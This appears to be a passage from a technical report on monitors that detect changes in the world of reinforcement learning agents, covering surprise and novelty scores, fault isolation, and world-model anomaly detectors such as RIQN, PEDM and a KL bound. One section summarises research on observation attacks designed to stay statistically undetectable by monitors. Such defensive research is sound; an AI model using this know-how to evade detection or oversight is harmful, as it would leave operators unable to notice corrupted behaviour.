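Burda and colleagues, in their paper on random networks, list four sources of prediction error: too little data, randomness in the thing predicted, a model that is too simple or lacks necessary information, and training that fails to find the best available model. Researchers call uncertainty from a lack of knowledge epistemic, and uncertainty from randomness in the world aleatoric. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) explains that more data can reduce epistemic uncertainty, but even infinite data would not remove aleatoric uncertainty.

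The standard illustration is the "noisy television" problem from research on curiosity. Researchers sometimes reward an agent for reaching places where its world model predicts badly, so that it explores and collects useful data. A television showing static defeats this scheme because the next frame is always unpredictable, so the agent keeps earning rewards by watching and stops exploring. According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), the problem emerged soon after the original work on curiosity in 1991, and the first proposed solution was to reward only prediction errors that shrink over time.

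Burda and colleagues put a television in a simulated maze of nine rooms and gave the agent an extra action that changed the channel. Learning slowed drastically, although in long runs some agents eventually reached the goal consistently. Better prediction would not solve the problem, because even with a perfect model, the average surprisal of a transition equals its entropy, a measure of its randomness, which stays high for static.

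A monitor that thresholds raw prediction error has the same weakness, and an advertising screen beside the aisle could set it off whenever the robot passes. One remedy is to subtract the error that is normal for each place. Bhaskara and Wang (2026) tested this idea for exploration in *Curiosity-Critic*, using a grid of 30 by 30 cells in which each cell shows the agent a pattern of 200 binary pixels. Each cell's pattern is fixed in one half of the grid and random on every visit in the other, where even the best possible prediction has an error of about 7.07.

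They gave agents different curiosity rewards and measured how well each agent's world model learned the fixed half, where lower error is better:

| Reward for exploring | Final error on the fixed half |
|---|---|
| Raw prediction error | 7.11 |
| Random network distillation on the pixels | 6.84 |
| None (random movement) | 2.35 |
| Random network distillation on the agent's position | 2.22 |
| Prediction error minus a learned estimate of the unavoidable error | 1.86 |

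Raw prediction error drew agents into the random half, where they learned nothing useful. The learned estimate worked well partly because it is easy to learn, since a network only has to find out how hard each cell is to predict. On the random cells, the estimate came within 5% of the true noise level after about 400 of the 35,000 steps. The experiment is small, and Bhaskara and Wang have not yet tried the method in complex environments.

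Random network distillation was designed to avoid the noisy television problem, because its target is a fixed function of the input. But when the input is random, every image is new, and the score stays high. A novelty score can therefore be as vulnerable to noise as a surprise score, depending on what the monitor feeds into it.

Ensemble disagreement is another way to separate randomness from ignorance. *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (2019) proposed training several prediction models and using the variance of their outputs as the curiosity reward. For M models with predictions ŝ′₁ to ŝ′_M and average prediction s̄′, the score is

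(1/M) · Σₘ ‖ŝ′ₘ − s̄′‖²

Suppose three models have plenty of data from a noisy state where outcomes vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. They have learned the average outcome, so they predict 0.01, −0.02 and 0.01. Their typical error is about 1, but their disagreement is only 0.0002. In the unfamiliar state 5, they extrapolate differently and predict 4.5, 3.9 and 2.7, which gives a disagreement of 0.56. The score is therefore high when the models lack data, but not when outcomes they have already learned about are random.

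The disagreement formula does not include the actual outcome s′. In the jump from 0.5 to −0.5, all the models would have predicted about 0.45, so their disagreement would have been close to zero. Disagreement therefore works like a novelty score for the state and action, and it responds to a changed rule only after the change has led the agent into unfamiliar states. Models with the same design and data can also make the same mistake. Mittag and colleagues warn against reading disagreement as a probability.

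The best sign of a changed rule is a large error in a familiar place where the models agree and predict little noise.

### Evidence from people

Psychologists and neuroscientists have studied whether novelty and surprise have different effects in people. In "oddball" experiments, participants hear a series of identical tones interrupted by a rare sound, such as a cow's moo. Researchers often call the brain's response to the rare sound a novelty response. Barto and colleagues argue that it is a response to surprise, since participants have all heard a cow before.

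Xu and colleagues designed a task to separate novelty from surprise. Twelve participants searched for a goal image by moving through a network of ten other images, choosing one of four buttons at each. Seven of the ten images formed a path to the goal, and the other three were traps. The participants had seen all the images beforehand, so novelty in this experiment means rarity. They took 118 actions on average to find the goal for the first time, whereas random choices would have taken about 10,000. After the participants had found the goal five times, the researchers secretly swapped two images on the path. The next search took 68 actions on average, compared with fewer than 20 just before the swap.

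The researchers then tested how well 13 algorithms explained the participants' choices. The best one used novelty as a reward for exploring and surprise to set the speed of learning. Seeking novelty explained the first search better than seeking surprise did. After the swap, the algorithm matched how quickly people adapted only when it used surprise, and its fitted learning rate was more than eight times higher for very surprising transitions than for expected ones. In recordings from ten of the participants, novelty and surprise correlated with brain activity at partly different times. Twelve people is a small sample, but the method identified the correct algorithm in simulated data from groups of the same size.

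The swap is hard to classify as one of the three changes. If the state is a position in the network, the same state now produces a different image, which is an observation change. If the state is the image, the same button now leads to a different state, which is a transition change. Surprise is high in either case, so the score alone cannot determine which type of change occurred.

In *States versus Rewards* (2010), Gläscher, Daw and colleagues separated surprise about states from surprise about rewards. Their participants made two left-or-right choices in a row, and each choice led to one of two images with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. For the first 80 trials, they followed instructions and received no money. They then learned what each final image was worth and chose freely for another 80 trials. On the first free trial, 13 of the 18 participants analysed made the better choice, which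 suggests they had learned the transitions without reward.

The study defines two errors:

- State prediction error: 1 − T(s, a, s′), where T is the learned probability of the transition. Once a participant has learned the probabilities, the common transition gives an error of 0.3 and the rare one 0.7.
- Reward prediction error: r + Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a), where r is the reward received and Q is the total future reward expected from a state and action.

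In brain scans, the state error correlated with activity in parts of the parietal and prefrontal cortex, including during the unrewarded trials. The reward error correlated with activity in the ventral striatum, deep in the brain. The state error explained the parietal activity better than the size of the reward error did, which is some evidence that this activity did not just reflect general alertness to unexpected events.

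The reward prediction error also responds when a wet floor makes the robot miss a delivery, so a monitor for reward changes needs a slightly different formula. It can use r − r̂(s, a, s′), where r̂ is the model's predicted reward for what actually happened. This difference stays near zero on the wet floor and jumps to one when the scanner credits a missing parcel.

### Which scores each change tends to raise

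The table applies these definitions to an agent whose policy and world model no longer learn. It includes unfamiliar states because they can raise every score even when no rule has changed.

| What happens | Novelty of the observation | Surprise at the next observation | Ensemble disagreement | Surprise at the reward, given the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observation change | High if the images look unusual; low if they are normal but delayed | High at the start; may fade if the distortion is constant | High if the images look unusual | Low, unless the distorted image hides the true outcome |
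| Transition change | Low at first; high if the agent ends up in unfamiliar states | High when the agent takes an affected action | Low at first; high in unfamiliar states | Low in familiar states |
| Reward change | Low | Low | Low | High when the agent receives an altered reward |
| Unfamiliar state, no rule changed | High if the state looks unfamiliar | High if the model extrapolates badly | Usually high | High if the reward prediction extrapolates badly |

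## When a sensor fault and a changed world look the same

A large prediction error in a familiar place is good evidence that some rule has changed, but either an observation change or a transition change can cause it. A monitor can therefore raise a correct alarm without being able to identify which change occurred. More data and better algorithms don't always help, because the monitor may lack access to the information needed to distinguish the two.

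### The argument

The argument has three premises:

1. A monitor receives the agent's observations, actions and rewards, but not the state of the world.
2. The result of any test that the monitor runs depends only on this record, plus any random numbers the test uses.
3. A particular sensor fault and a particular change in the world lead to the same probability distribution of observations and rewards for every sequence of actions.

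So no test on the record can distinguish that fault from that change. If a test reports a sensor fault in 70% of the runs in which the sensor is faulty, it also reports one in 70% of the runs in which the world has changed. Choosing different actions doesn't help, because the two cases look the same no matter what the agent does.

The word "every" in premise 3 matters because if even one sequence of actions would lead to different observations, that sequence can serve as a test, although the agent may never carry it out. Even if no such sequence exists, both cases may differ clearly from normal operation, so the monitor may detect that something is wrong without being able to tell which case it is.

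### A slow robot or a faulty speedometer

Suppose the warehouse robot has a speedometer that measures how fast its body moves over the floor. The robot's program commands 1 metre per second, and the speedometer reads 0.8. Either the speedometer is wrong or the wheels are slipping.

Let the true speed be k times the commanded speed, and the reading c times the true speed, so that

reading = c × k × command

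During training, c and k were both 1. A speedometer that reads 20% low has c = 0.8 and k = 1, while wheels that lose 20% of their speed have c = 1 and k = 0.8. Both give a reading of 0.8 times the command at any speed. So does a mixture of the two, such as c = 0.9 and k ≈ 0.89. Another hour of driving would make the estimate of c × k more precise, but would not show what c and k are separately.

A beacon that measures the robot's position can distinguish the two explanations. After 10 seconds it reads 10 metres if the speedometer is wrong and 8 metres if the wheels slip. If the beacon is noisy, telling them apart reliably takes time. When the beacon's errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 metres and the monitor picks the explanation whose predicted position is closer to the reading, it is wrong 42% of the time after one second and about 2% of the time after ten.

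Rewards can also distinguish the two explanations. If the delivery bay is 10 metres ahead, the robot earns its point after 10 seconds in one case and after 12.5 seconds in the other. The explanations are indistinguishable only where no reward or landmark reveals the distance travelled.

### The mirrored camera

Wibowo and colleagues describe a case in which even detection fails at first. An agent starts on the left with probability 0.7, and its camera shows the correct side. Then the probability of starting on the left drops to 0.3, and the camera image is mirrored. The agent still sees "left" with probability 0.7, because it now starts on the right with that probability and the mirrored image shows the right as the left. The probability of being on the left and seeing "left" has fallen from 0.7 to zero, but a monitor that has only the images can't observe this.

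The changes become visible when the agent moves. Suppose there are only two positions, with a wall beyond each. Before the changes, an agent that saw "left" and moved right would next see "right". With the mirrored camera, an agent that sees "left" is on the right, so when it moves right it hits the wall and still sees "left".

This shows that something has changed, but it doesn't show that the camera is at fault. Reversed steering, with a normal camera and the original starting probabilities, would produce exactly the same images:

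| | Before | Mirrored camera, new starting probabilities | Reversed steering, original starting probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of really starting on the left | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Probability that the first image shows "left" | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Next image after "left" and a command to go right | "right" | "left" | "left" |
| Next image after "left" and a command to go left | "left" | "right" | "right" |

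The last two columns also match when the first image shows "right", and they keep matching however long the agent moves around. The sensor fault and the changed world differ only in which real position goes with which image. A delivery bay on the right would make the two cases distinguishable, because the agent would earn its reward while seeing "left" in one case and "right" in the other. Wibowo and colleagues leave the general problem of identifying an unknown change from interaction data to future research.

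### Detection and isolation in control engineering

Control engineers have long distinguished detecting a fault from isolating it, which means finding where it is. They commonly divide faults into those of sensors, actuators (such as motors) and the plant, the machine or process under control. In this report's terms, a sensor fault is an observation change, and actuator and plant faults are transition changes.

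*Active Fault Isolation for Discrete Event Systems* (2023) calls a system diagnosable if observations reveal, within a bounded number of events, that a fault has occurred, and isolatable if they also reveal the type of fault. Isolation is harder to guarantee because it depends on all the possible faults together, while engineers can check the detectability of each fault by itself, as *Fault Detection and Isolation Tools (FDITOOLS) User's Guide* (2017) explains.

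Taheri, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Fault Identification via Mirror Descent Learning*, express this dependence geometrically. They represent each fault by the direction in which it pushes the sensor readings and their rates of change. A fault can be isolated if and only if its direction is not a combination of the other faults' directions, which means that the angle between its direction and the space spanned by the others is greater than zero.

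A simplified version for the warehouse robot lists how far each fault shifts the speed reading and the beacon reading after 10 seconds:

- The speedometer reads low: (−0.2, 0)
- The wheels slip: (−0.2, −2)
- The beacon reads 2 metres short: (0, −2)

With the speed reading alone, a faulty speedometer and slipping wheels both give −0.2, so the monitor can't tell which one occurred. Adding the beacon reading gives them different directions, (−0.2, 0) for the speedometer and (−0.2, −2) for the wheels. But if the beacon can also fail, slipping wheels look the same as the speedometer and beacon failing together, because (−0.2, 0) + (0, −2) = (−0.2, −2).

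*Active Fault Isolation for Discrete Event Systems* explicitly assumes that only one fault occurs at a time, which removes this ambiguity. The assumption is reasonable for parts that wear out independently, but less so for two sensors that share a power supply.

### Ways to separate the explanations

A second sensor, like the beacon, is the most direct remedy. Its readings have to differ between the two explanations, and it must not fail in the same way at the same time as the first. A second speedometer of the same model would expose a loose wire in one of them, but not a calibration error in both. Caltech's *A New Approach to Autonomous Vehicle Safety* notes that redundant systems have worked well on spacecraft but make them heavier and more expensive.

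A monitor can use a known landmark to check one part of the loop while holding another fixed. If the robot's charging dock clamps it in front of a printed card, its position is known and the camera should always produce the same picture. If the picture changes, the likely cause is the camera or the lighting, not the wheels. This works only if the card hasn't moved or faded and something other than the camera confirms that the robot is docked.

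Deliberate test actions require no new hardware. Kong, McMahon and Lahijanian (2025), in *Bayesian Diagnosability and Active Fault Identification*, give the example of lightly tapping the brakes to expose a fault that normal driving hides. They also describe two systems that each have two controls and differ only in that one system's second control works at half strength. If the controller never uses the second control, both systems produce the same measurements, and no amount of data can show which system it is controlling.

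Their measure of diagnosability is the average squared gap between the measurements predicted by the true model and by its closest rival, scaled by the expected noise. Suppose the second control is steering. While the robot drives straight, the gap is zero. If its program commands a turn of 0.2 radians per second, the models predict 0.2 and 0.1. With a noise variance of 0.01, the scaled squared gap for that step is 0.1² / 0.01 = 1, and evidence starts to accumulate.

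Test actions help only if the explanations predict different results for some action. In the speedometer example, they predict the same result for every action, because both faults scale every reading by 0.8. If the speedometer instead read 0.2 metres per second too low at every speed, stopping the robot would distinguish the two explanations, because the reading would be −0.2 with a faulty speedometer and zero with slipping wheels.

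In *GalilAI*, Sontakke, Iota and colleagues (2021) applied test actions to reinforcement learning. They imagine an agent that has learned to land an aircraft in crosswinds. If an engine fails, the agent might attribute the odd observations to a strong crosswind and send more fuel to the engines, which could be disastrous. An experienced pilot might instead swing the nose from side to side and infer from the sluggish response that an engine has failed.

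The method first finds the training environments that most resemble the new one. If a robot fails to lift a block, for example, these are the environments with heavy blocks. It then searches for a sequence of actions that splits the resulting observations into two well-separated groups. If the new environment is alone in its group, the method treats this as a change in something that was constant during training, such as the health of a motor.

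The team tested this on a simulated three-fingered robot that had trained with blocks of varying mass or size. The method detected changes in the robot's sensor frame rate perfectly over ten random seeds. It also detected large changes in motor damping but often missed small ones. In separate tests with simulated walking robots, it performed poorly when a robot's mass changed by only 20%. Some of the learned experiments were easy to interpret, such as a free fall to measure gravity and a headstand to test mass without depending on friction.

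These results show that active tests can distinguish a familiar cause from an unfamiliar one, but not that the method can identify the unfamiliar cause. The method outputs only "yes" or "no", and a changed frame rate and a changed motor both count as "yes".

Test actions can also be dangerous. In *Planning for an Uncertain Future*, a thesis on autonomous spacecraft, Ragan (2025) developed a planner that considers sensor and thruster faults together. This is necessary because the spacecraft's estimated position depends on which sensors work, and the evidence about the sensors depends on its position. The planner simulates many possible futures and selects the actions that should narrow down the fault fastest. A safer version also requires the probability of staying out of danger to remain above a set level at each step.

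Ragan demonstrated the difference with a robot that floats on a cushion of air towards a model comet after both its braking thrusters have failed. Under the version that maximizes information without regard to safety, the robot hits the comet. Under the safer version, it turns, identifies the failed thrusters and steers away. Both versions choose from a finite list of possible faults and assume that the fault doesn't change during the test.

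The remaining option is to use prior knowledge of which faults are likely. Suppose maintenance records show that when this robot's speed reading drops, the speedometer is the cause nine times out of ten. A monitor can then assign a probability of 0.9 to a speedometer fault. Further readings of 0.8 are equally likely under both explanations, so after a thousand of them the probability is still 0.9. The monitor would be right in most cases, but only because of the records, and it could be wrong far more often in a week when a leaking roof wets the floor.

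A list of likely faults may also omit the true one. Kong and colleagues note that the usual Bayesian calculation can then assign a high probability to a fault that hasn't occurred, because it fits the data better than the others on the list. They add a statistical test that rejects any explanation whose prediction errors don't match the expected noise. If the test rejects every explanation, the method treats them all as equally uncertain instead of picking the least bad one. The test can catch an omitted fault only if its effects on the data differ from those of every fault on the list.

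People face the same problem when a movement misses its target. *Towards a neuro-computational account of prism adaptation* describes research in which a force field, which disturbs only movement, also changed people's sensory calibration. The proposed explanation is that the nervous system, uncertain about the source of the error, attributed part of it to the senses.

### Corruption that leaves no statistical trace

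All these remedies become less reliable if someone is deliberately corrupting the observations. *Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) shows that an adversary who controls an agent's observations can sometimes reduce the agent's reward without changing the distribution of its observations and actions. No test on the record of those observations and actions can then detect the attack better than guessing. This is worse than the speedometer example, where the monitor detects that something is wrong.

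A small but nonzero divergence limits how well any test can perform. For example, if the divergence is 0.1 over a whole run (using natural logarithms) and the monitor may raise false alarms in 3% of clean runs, the formula that Franzmeyer and colleagues use implies that the monitor can catch at most about 17% of corrupted runs. Longer runs help only if the divergence grows with the length of the record.

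Having to avoid detection can limit the damage an attacker does. In a one-step example, an agent that normally earns 1 point earns none under an unrestricted attack and 1/6 of a point on average under an undetectable one. In four simulated control tasks, a detector caught conventional attacks almost every time but rarely caught attacks designed to keep the divergence small. Ten people who watched videos of two of the tasks also found these attacks much harder to spot.

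The result applies to an agent that has no trustworthy reward signal or other independent information while it operates. Franzmeyer and colleagues therefore call for defences in the hardware and the wider system as well as better detectors. A beacon that the adversary can't reach would again give the monitor two different sources to compare.

### If the response is to stop anyway

Stopping at every alarm, whatever its cause, is reasonable for a slow robot in an empty aisle, where stopping is safe and causes little disruption. In other settings, stopping can itself do harm. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) point out in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* that a robot must always choose some action, and that a fallback can create new hazards. For instance, a delivery drone that lands after an alarm might come down on a busy road. If a sensor is faulty, the fallback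 may also need another source of information.

Spacecraft traditionally respond to faults by entering a "safe mode" while engineers on the ground diagnose the problem. Caltech notes that danger can arise too quickly for this. The robot in Ragan's experiment would hit the comet within seconds if it did nothing.

Even in the warehouse, the right response can depend on the cause. Suppose the robot approaches a person and must stay below its limit of 0.5 metres per second. Its controller adjusts the wheels until the speedometer reads 0.5.

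| | Speedometer reads 20% low | Wheels lose 20% of their speed |
|---|---|---|
| True speed when the reading is 0.5 m/s | 0.625 m/s, above the limit | 0.5 m/s, at the limit |
| Should the controller rely on the speedometer? | No | Yes |
| Stopping distance at a given true speed | Normal | Probably longer |
| Repair | Recalibrate or replace the sensor | Dry the floor or change the tyres |
| Other robots in the aisle | Unaffected | Probably affected |

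If the monitor can't identify the cause, the controller can still choose a response that is safe in both cases. It can command 0.5 metres per second without correcting for the low reading, and brake early. The true speed is then 0.5 if the speedometer is faulty and 0.4 if the wheels are slipping. In the second case, the robot takes 25% longer to pass the person than it would at the limit. That delay is small, but a response that must be safe under every possible explanation becomes more restrictive as the number of explanations grows, and for some sets of explanations no such response exists.

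## Monitors that compare a world model's predictions with events

Engineers usually discard a world model once it has helped to train a policy. A monitor can instead use the model while the agent works, to compute a surprise score from its prediction errors. The score can indicate that something has changed, but not necessarily what.

### From prediction to alarm

Most of these monitors follow the same steps:

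1. Predict: the world model takes the recent history and the action that the policy has just chosen, and predicts the next observation or internal state.
2. Wait: the agent carries out the action and its sensors deliver the real observation.
3. Compare: the monitor computes a score from the difference.
4. Accumulate: it combines the scores of several steps, so that one noisy reading does not set it off.
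5. Raise an alarm: it does this when the combined score passes a threshold.

A standard method for step 4 is CUSUM (cumulative sum), which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. In a simple form it keeps a running total

G_t = max(0, G_{t−1} + A_t − k)

where A_t is the score at step t and k is an allowance slightly above the normal score. Suppose the normal score is 0.10, k is 0.15 and the alarm threshold is 0.20. One glitch with a score of 0.30 raises the total to 0.15, and three normal steps bring it back to zero. A wet floor that raises every score to 0.22 produces totals of 0.07, 0.14 and 0.21, so the alarm comes at the third step.

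### RIQN, an early baseline

Danesh and Fern proposed the recurrent implicit quantile network (RIQN) in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* as a baseline for later work. A quantile network takes a fraction between 0 and 1 as an extra input and outputs the value below which that fraction of outcomes should fall. Given 0.9, for example, it might output a speed that the robot exceeds one time in ten. Random fractions therefore produce random samples of what may happen next. The network is recurrent, meaning it has a memory of earlier observations. In one simulated task, removing this memory lowered the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.78.

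The monitor uses an ensemble of five models and draws eight samples from each. Its score is the average absolute difference between the 40 samples and the real observation, and CUSUM turns the scores into alarms. The models can also predict 10 or 20 steps ahead by feeding their own predictions back in. Longer predictions made it easier to detect a sensor that drifted slowly, because the error had time to grow. One-step predictions worked better for a sensor that suddenly went dead.

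RIQN raised false alarms at roughly 10% of normal time steps, or about 50 times in a 500-step run. Danesh and Fern consider this rate far too high for practical use. RIQN also predicts the next observation from earlier observations alone, without the agent's action, so its predictions have to allow for everything the policy might do. If the warehouse robot turns left at a junction half the time and right the other half, RIQN's predictions cover both turns. A fault that sends the robot right when the command was "left" could therefore go undetected.

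### PEDM, which includes the action

Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, gave the prediction model the action as well as the state. Their probabilistic ensemble dynamics model, PEDM, consists of five neural networks, each fitted to a different random resample of clean data. Each network predicts a normal distribution for every variable in the next state. The monitor draws 200 samples, called particles, from each network, which gives 1,000 possible next states. It then keeps the smallest error:

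A = minᵢ (1/d) · ‖s′ − ŝ′ᵢ‖²

where d is the number of state variables and ŝ′ᵢ is the i-th particle.

Taking the minimum means an event counts as normal if even one particle is accurate. Suppose the warehouse robot reaches a crossing where it either advances 2 metres or waits, depending on traffic, and the networks predict a mean of 1 metre with a standard deviation of 1. If the robot advances 2 metres, nothing is wrong, and the smallest error is close to zero, whereas the average squared error of the particles is about 2. But the smallest error would also be close to zero if the robot broke down 1 metre into the crossing, so the monitor would miss the breakdown. With enough particles, the minimum would approach zero for almost any event, though Haider and colleagues did not see this happen with 200 per network.

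They tested PEDM on four simulated machines by changing the mass of body parts, altering the commands or applying an outside force. For severe changes, PEDM's AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.96, and RIQN's between 0.42 and 0.67. They could not reproduce RIQN's published results on an older benchmark, so their version may have been weaker than the original. For minor changes, mostly of 1%, PEDM scored between 0.47 and 0.58, which is close to guessing. Those changes altered the agent's reward by no more than 1%.

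The team also tried using the spread of the particles as the score, without using the actual outcome. The AUROC for severe changes fell to between 0.48 and 0.74. This fits the earlier point that ensemble disagreement doesn't depend on the outcome.

PEDM still needs a threshold. One option is the highest score in a set of clean runs, which worked reasonably well for three of the four machines. On the fourth, a simulated running animal called HalfCheetah, it gave an F1 score of only 0.60, while using the average clean score gave 0.83. (F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of anomalies the monitor catches; 1 is perfect.) HalfCheetah's runs lasted 1,000 steps, compared with 150 or 200 for the others, and a longer record is likely to have a higher maximum score. The amount of clean data collected can therefore change how strict the monitor is, even when the rule stays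 the same.

### The KL bound

Zollicoffer and colleagues avoid this problem by computing the threshold from the world model itself. Their method uses DreamerV2, a world model whose internal state z is a probability distribution. The model also carries a memory h of earlier observations and actions. By blanking the memory, withholding the latest image x, or both, the monitor can obtain four estimates of the internal state:

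- p(z | h, x), the full estimate, from the memory and the image
- p(z | h), from the memory alone
- p(z | h₀, x), from the image alone, where h₀ is a blank memory
- p(z | h₀), from neither

A step counts as normal if

KL[p(z | h, x) ‖ p(z | h)] ≤ KL[p(z | h, x) ‖ p(z | h₀)] − KL[p(z | h, x) ‖ p(z | h₀, x)]

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The left side is the surprise, or how far the new image moves the estimate away from what the memory predicted. The first term on the right measures how far the full estimate is from an estimate based on nothing. The second measures how far it is from an estimate based on the image alone. Subtracting one from the other gives the average of ln[p(z | h₀, x) / p(z | h₀)] under the full estimate, which measures how much the image, by itself, helps to reach that estimate. The monitor raises an alarm when the surprise is greater than this help.

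Suppose z has only two values, "stopped before the line" and "rolled past it". After a braking command, the memory gives a probability of 0.9 for "stopped". With neither source, the probability of "stopped" is 0.5. Bayes' rule combines the two sources into the full estimate.

| | Dry floor | Wet floor |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "stopped" from memory alone | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Probability of "stopped" from the image alone | 0.85 | 0.05 |
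| Probability of "stopped" from both | 0.98 | 0.32 |
| Surprise (left side) | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Distance from the estimate based on nothing | 0.60 | 0.07 |
| Distance from the estimate based on the image alone | 0.10 | 0.37 |
| Threshold (right side) | 0.50 | −0.30 |
| Alarm | No | Yes |

The image conflicts with the memory on the wet floor, so the surprise rises and the threshold falls. A divergence can't be negative, so a threshold below zero always triggers the alarm.

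The monitor recomputes its threshold at every step, so nobody has to tune it. RIQN needs two settings, and values that suit one environment may fail in another. But the monitor's threshold has no setting to adjust, so a warehouse manager who wants fewer interruptions can't raise it without giving up the method's main advantage.

The bound also isn't strictly guaranteed to hold. Its proof assumes a perfectly trained model whose surprise is zero in normal conditions. The Kullback–Leibler divergence also isn't a true distance, because going from one distribution to another through a third can give a smaller total than going directly. Zollicoffer and colleagues acknowledge that the inequality can therefore fail when nothing new has happened, and they call it a useful approximation.

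### Tests of the KL bound

The team tested the bound in MiniGrid, a set of small grid puzzles, in four Atari games and in four simulated bodies from the DeepMind Control suite. In each case they trained an agent under normal conditions, changed the environment and kept the policy fixed. The false-alarm rates come from the unchanged environments:

| | KL bound | RIQN |
|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid puzzle with a key and a door | At most 0.01 | 0.52 |
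| Atari, average | At most 0.01 | 0.31 |
| DeepMind Control, average | At most 0.01 | 0.28 |

RIQN did this badly even though the team adjusted its settings for each environment. Its false alarms also make its detection delays hard to interpret. When the team added weak noise to images of a balancing pole, RIQN's average delay was 3.7 steps and the KL bound's was 24.1. But RIQN's false-alarm rate reached 0.68 in the pole task, so it would often have raised an alarm within a few steps even without the noise.

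The AUROC results vary widely. Zollicoffer and colleagues calculated them from the surprise alone, so they measure how well surprise ranks events. Only the delays and false alarms test the complete inequality.

| Environment | Change | Type of change | AUROC | Mean delay, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway (Atari) | Cars become invisible but still move | Observation | At least 0.99 | At most 0.01 |
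| Running quadruped | Strong image noise | Observation | At least 0.99 | 3.8 |
| Walking figure | Weak image noise | Observation | 0.57 | 17.6 |
| MiniGrid | Movement commands reversed | Transition | 0.99 | At most 0.01 |
| Walking figure | Much higher friction | Transition | At least 0.99 | 5.9 |
| Boxing (Atari) | One of the agent's arms disabled | Transition | 0.71 | 52.6 |
| Running quadruped | Joints more heavily damped | Transition | 0.51 | 90 to 113 |

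On the quadruped, surprise distinguished strong sensor noise from normal operation almost perfectly but detected stiffer joints no better than guessing. On the walking figure, however, changes in friction were much easier to detect than weak noise. The size of a change and how visibly it alters the next image seem to matter at least as much as its type.

The results also depend on the world model. On three changes to Freeway, DreamerV2 gave AUROCs of 0.985 or more, while a transformer-based model gave 0.68 to 0.88. The bound doesn't work with a world model that generates images directly, because such a model lacks the internal state the bound requires. For that kind of model, the team instead compared predicted images with reconstructed ones, which requires a tuned threshold.

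### The fake goal

Another of the team's experiments shows how a monitor can raise an alarm even when the rules haven't changed. In a MiniGrid puzzle, the agent starts on the left, opens a door and walks to a goal on the right. The team disabled the goal and counted a transition as anomalous only if the agent interacted with it. The KL bound's accuracy was 0.49 and RIQN's was 0.21.

Zollicoffer and colleagues trace the problem to the policy. A trained agent walks from left to right and has no reason to look at the back of the door. The world model learns from what the agent sees, so it had little or no data on the back of the door, and the monitor flagged that view. When the team trained an agent from both sides of the door, accuracy rose to 0.91.

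In this report's terms, the back of the door is an unfamiliar state, and only the goal had changed. The experiment also shows that as a policy improves, it repeats fewer and better routes, which leaves the world model with less varied data. An expert warehouse robot might therefore trigger alarms in places that a clumsy one visited many times. Wider exploration helps, but someone has to know which experience is missing, and exploring in a real warehouse means letting the robot make more mistakes.

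### Robots and cranes

*World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference* (Domberg and Schildbach, 2025) applies the method to simulated robots and a real drone. The agents use DreamerV3, a successor to DreamerV2. At every step, the world model predicts the next 16 observations and rewards, using the actions the policy would choose along the way. Once those steps have passed, the monitor averages the absolute differences between the predicted and actual values to get a score. A sudden change shows up in the score gradually, because the first affected observation makes up only one sixteenth of the average.

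In one simulation, the researchers increased gravity by 50% while a figure was walking. The figure dropped to its knees, and the observation error rose with each later fall. In another, they tripled the gear ratio of a robot arm's elbow while the arm held a ball at a target. The average error rose from about 0.4 to 1.0, and the largest discrepancy was in the elbow's rotation speed, which pointed to the damaged joint. But the error had reached about 1.5 earlier in the run, when the healthy arm was fetching the ball, so a fixed threshold low enough to catch the fault would also have flagged this normal movement. A matched-time comparison avoids this problem by comparing the error with clean runs at the same step, but it only works if runs follow a similar schedule.

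The real drone, which weighed 600 grams, was flying around the corners of a one-metre square when someone hit it with a broomstick. The prediction error peaked clearly and returned to its earlier level when the drone recovered its balance. Even before the blow, the error was larger and more variable than in a simulated version of the test, partly because the real drone climbed more slowly than the simulated one. The real test was a single flight with one blow, so it shows that the method can work on hardware but gives no detection rate. Domberg and Schildbach also warn against treating prediction error as a direct measure of safety, because errors of the same size can carry different risks. For example, a car can correct an error in its forward motion more easily than a sideways one.

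In *Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)*, Beddow, Mavroghenis and colleagues (2026) ran a larger hardware test on a scaled-down industrial problem, a robotic crane. They recorded 240 runs, of which 80 were normal, 40 included a blow to the load or cable, and 120 had a weakened motor. Human operators controlled the crane instead of a reinforcement learning agent, but the world model received each command and predicted the crane's next state in the same way.

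AWARE computes two scores. One is the usual prediction error. The other measures how far an estimate of the crane's hidden properties, such as the strength of each motor, is from normal. A second network makes this estimate from the crane's recent movements. The team trained both networks in simulation with motors at 50% to 150% of their normal strength, so the estimator could learn how a weak motor affects the crane's movements.

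The second score was most useful when the data were noisy. The team compared accurate motion tracking with ordinary cameras using average precision, which summarizes the share of alarms that are correct as the threshold varies. Random scores have an average precision of 0.17.

| Monitor | Motion tracking | Cameras only |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error from a transformer world model | 0.84 | 0.41 |
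| AWARE with the same kind of world model | 0.93 | 0.77 |

With cameras only, AWARE also identified the weakened motor in 88% of cases, though its estimate took about 80 steps, or four seconds, to settle. Of its two scores, the estimate of hidden properties mostly caught motors running at 75% or 50% of normal speed, which were within the training range. Prediction error was better at catching the blows and the more severe motor faults. The team excluded runs in which the cameras failed, so the experiment tests transition changes against a noisy background, not observation changes.

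### Large pretrained models

Much of the 2026 work builds on large pretrained video models. Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, used a video compressor from NVIDIA's Cosmos family. Because the compressor handled most of the visual processing, they only had to train a world model with fewer than 600,000 parameters, about a twentieth the size of comparable detectors.

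The first test used a simulated task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block into a slot. Recolouring the block (an observation change) and reducing its friction (a transition change) both generally raised the model's uncertainty above its normal level. The uncertainty score therefore detects both kinds of change but doesn't by itself tell them apart.

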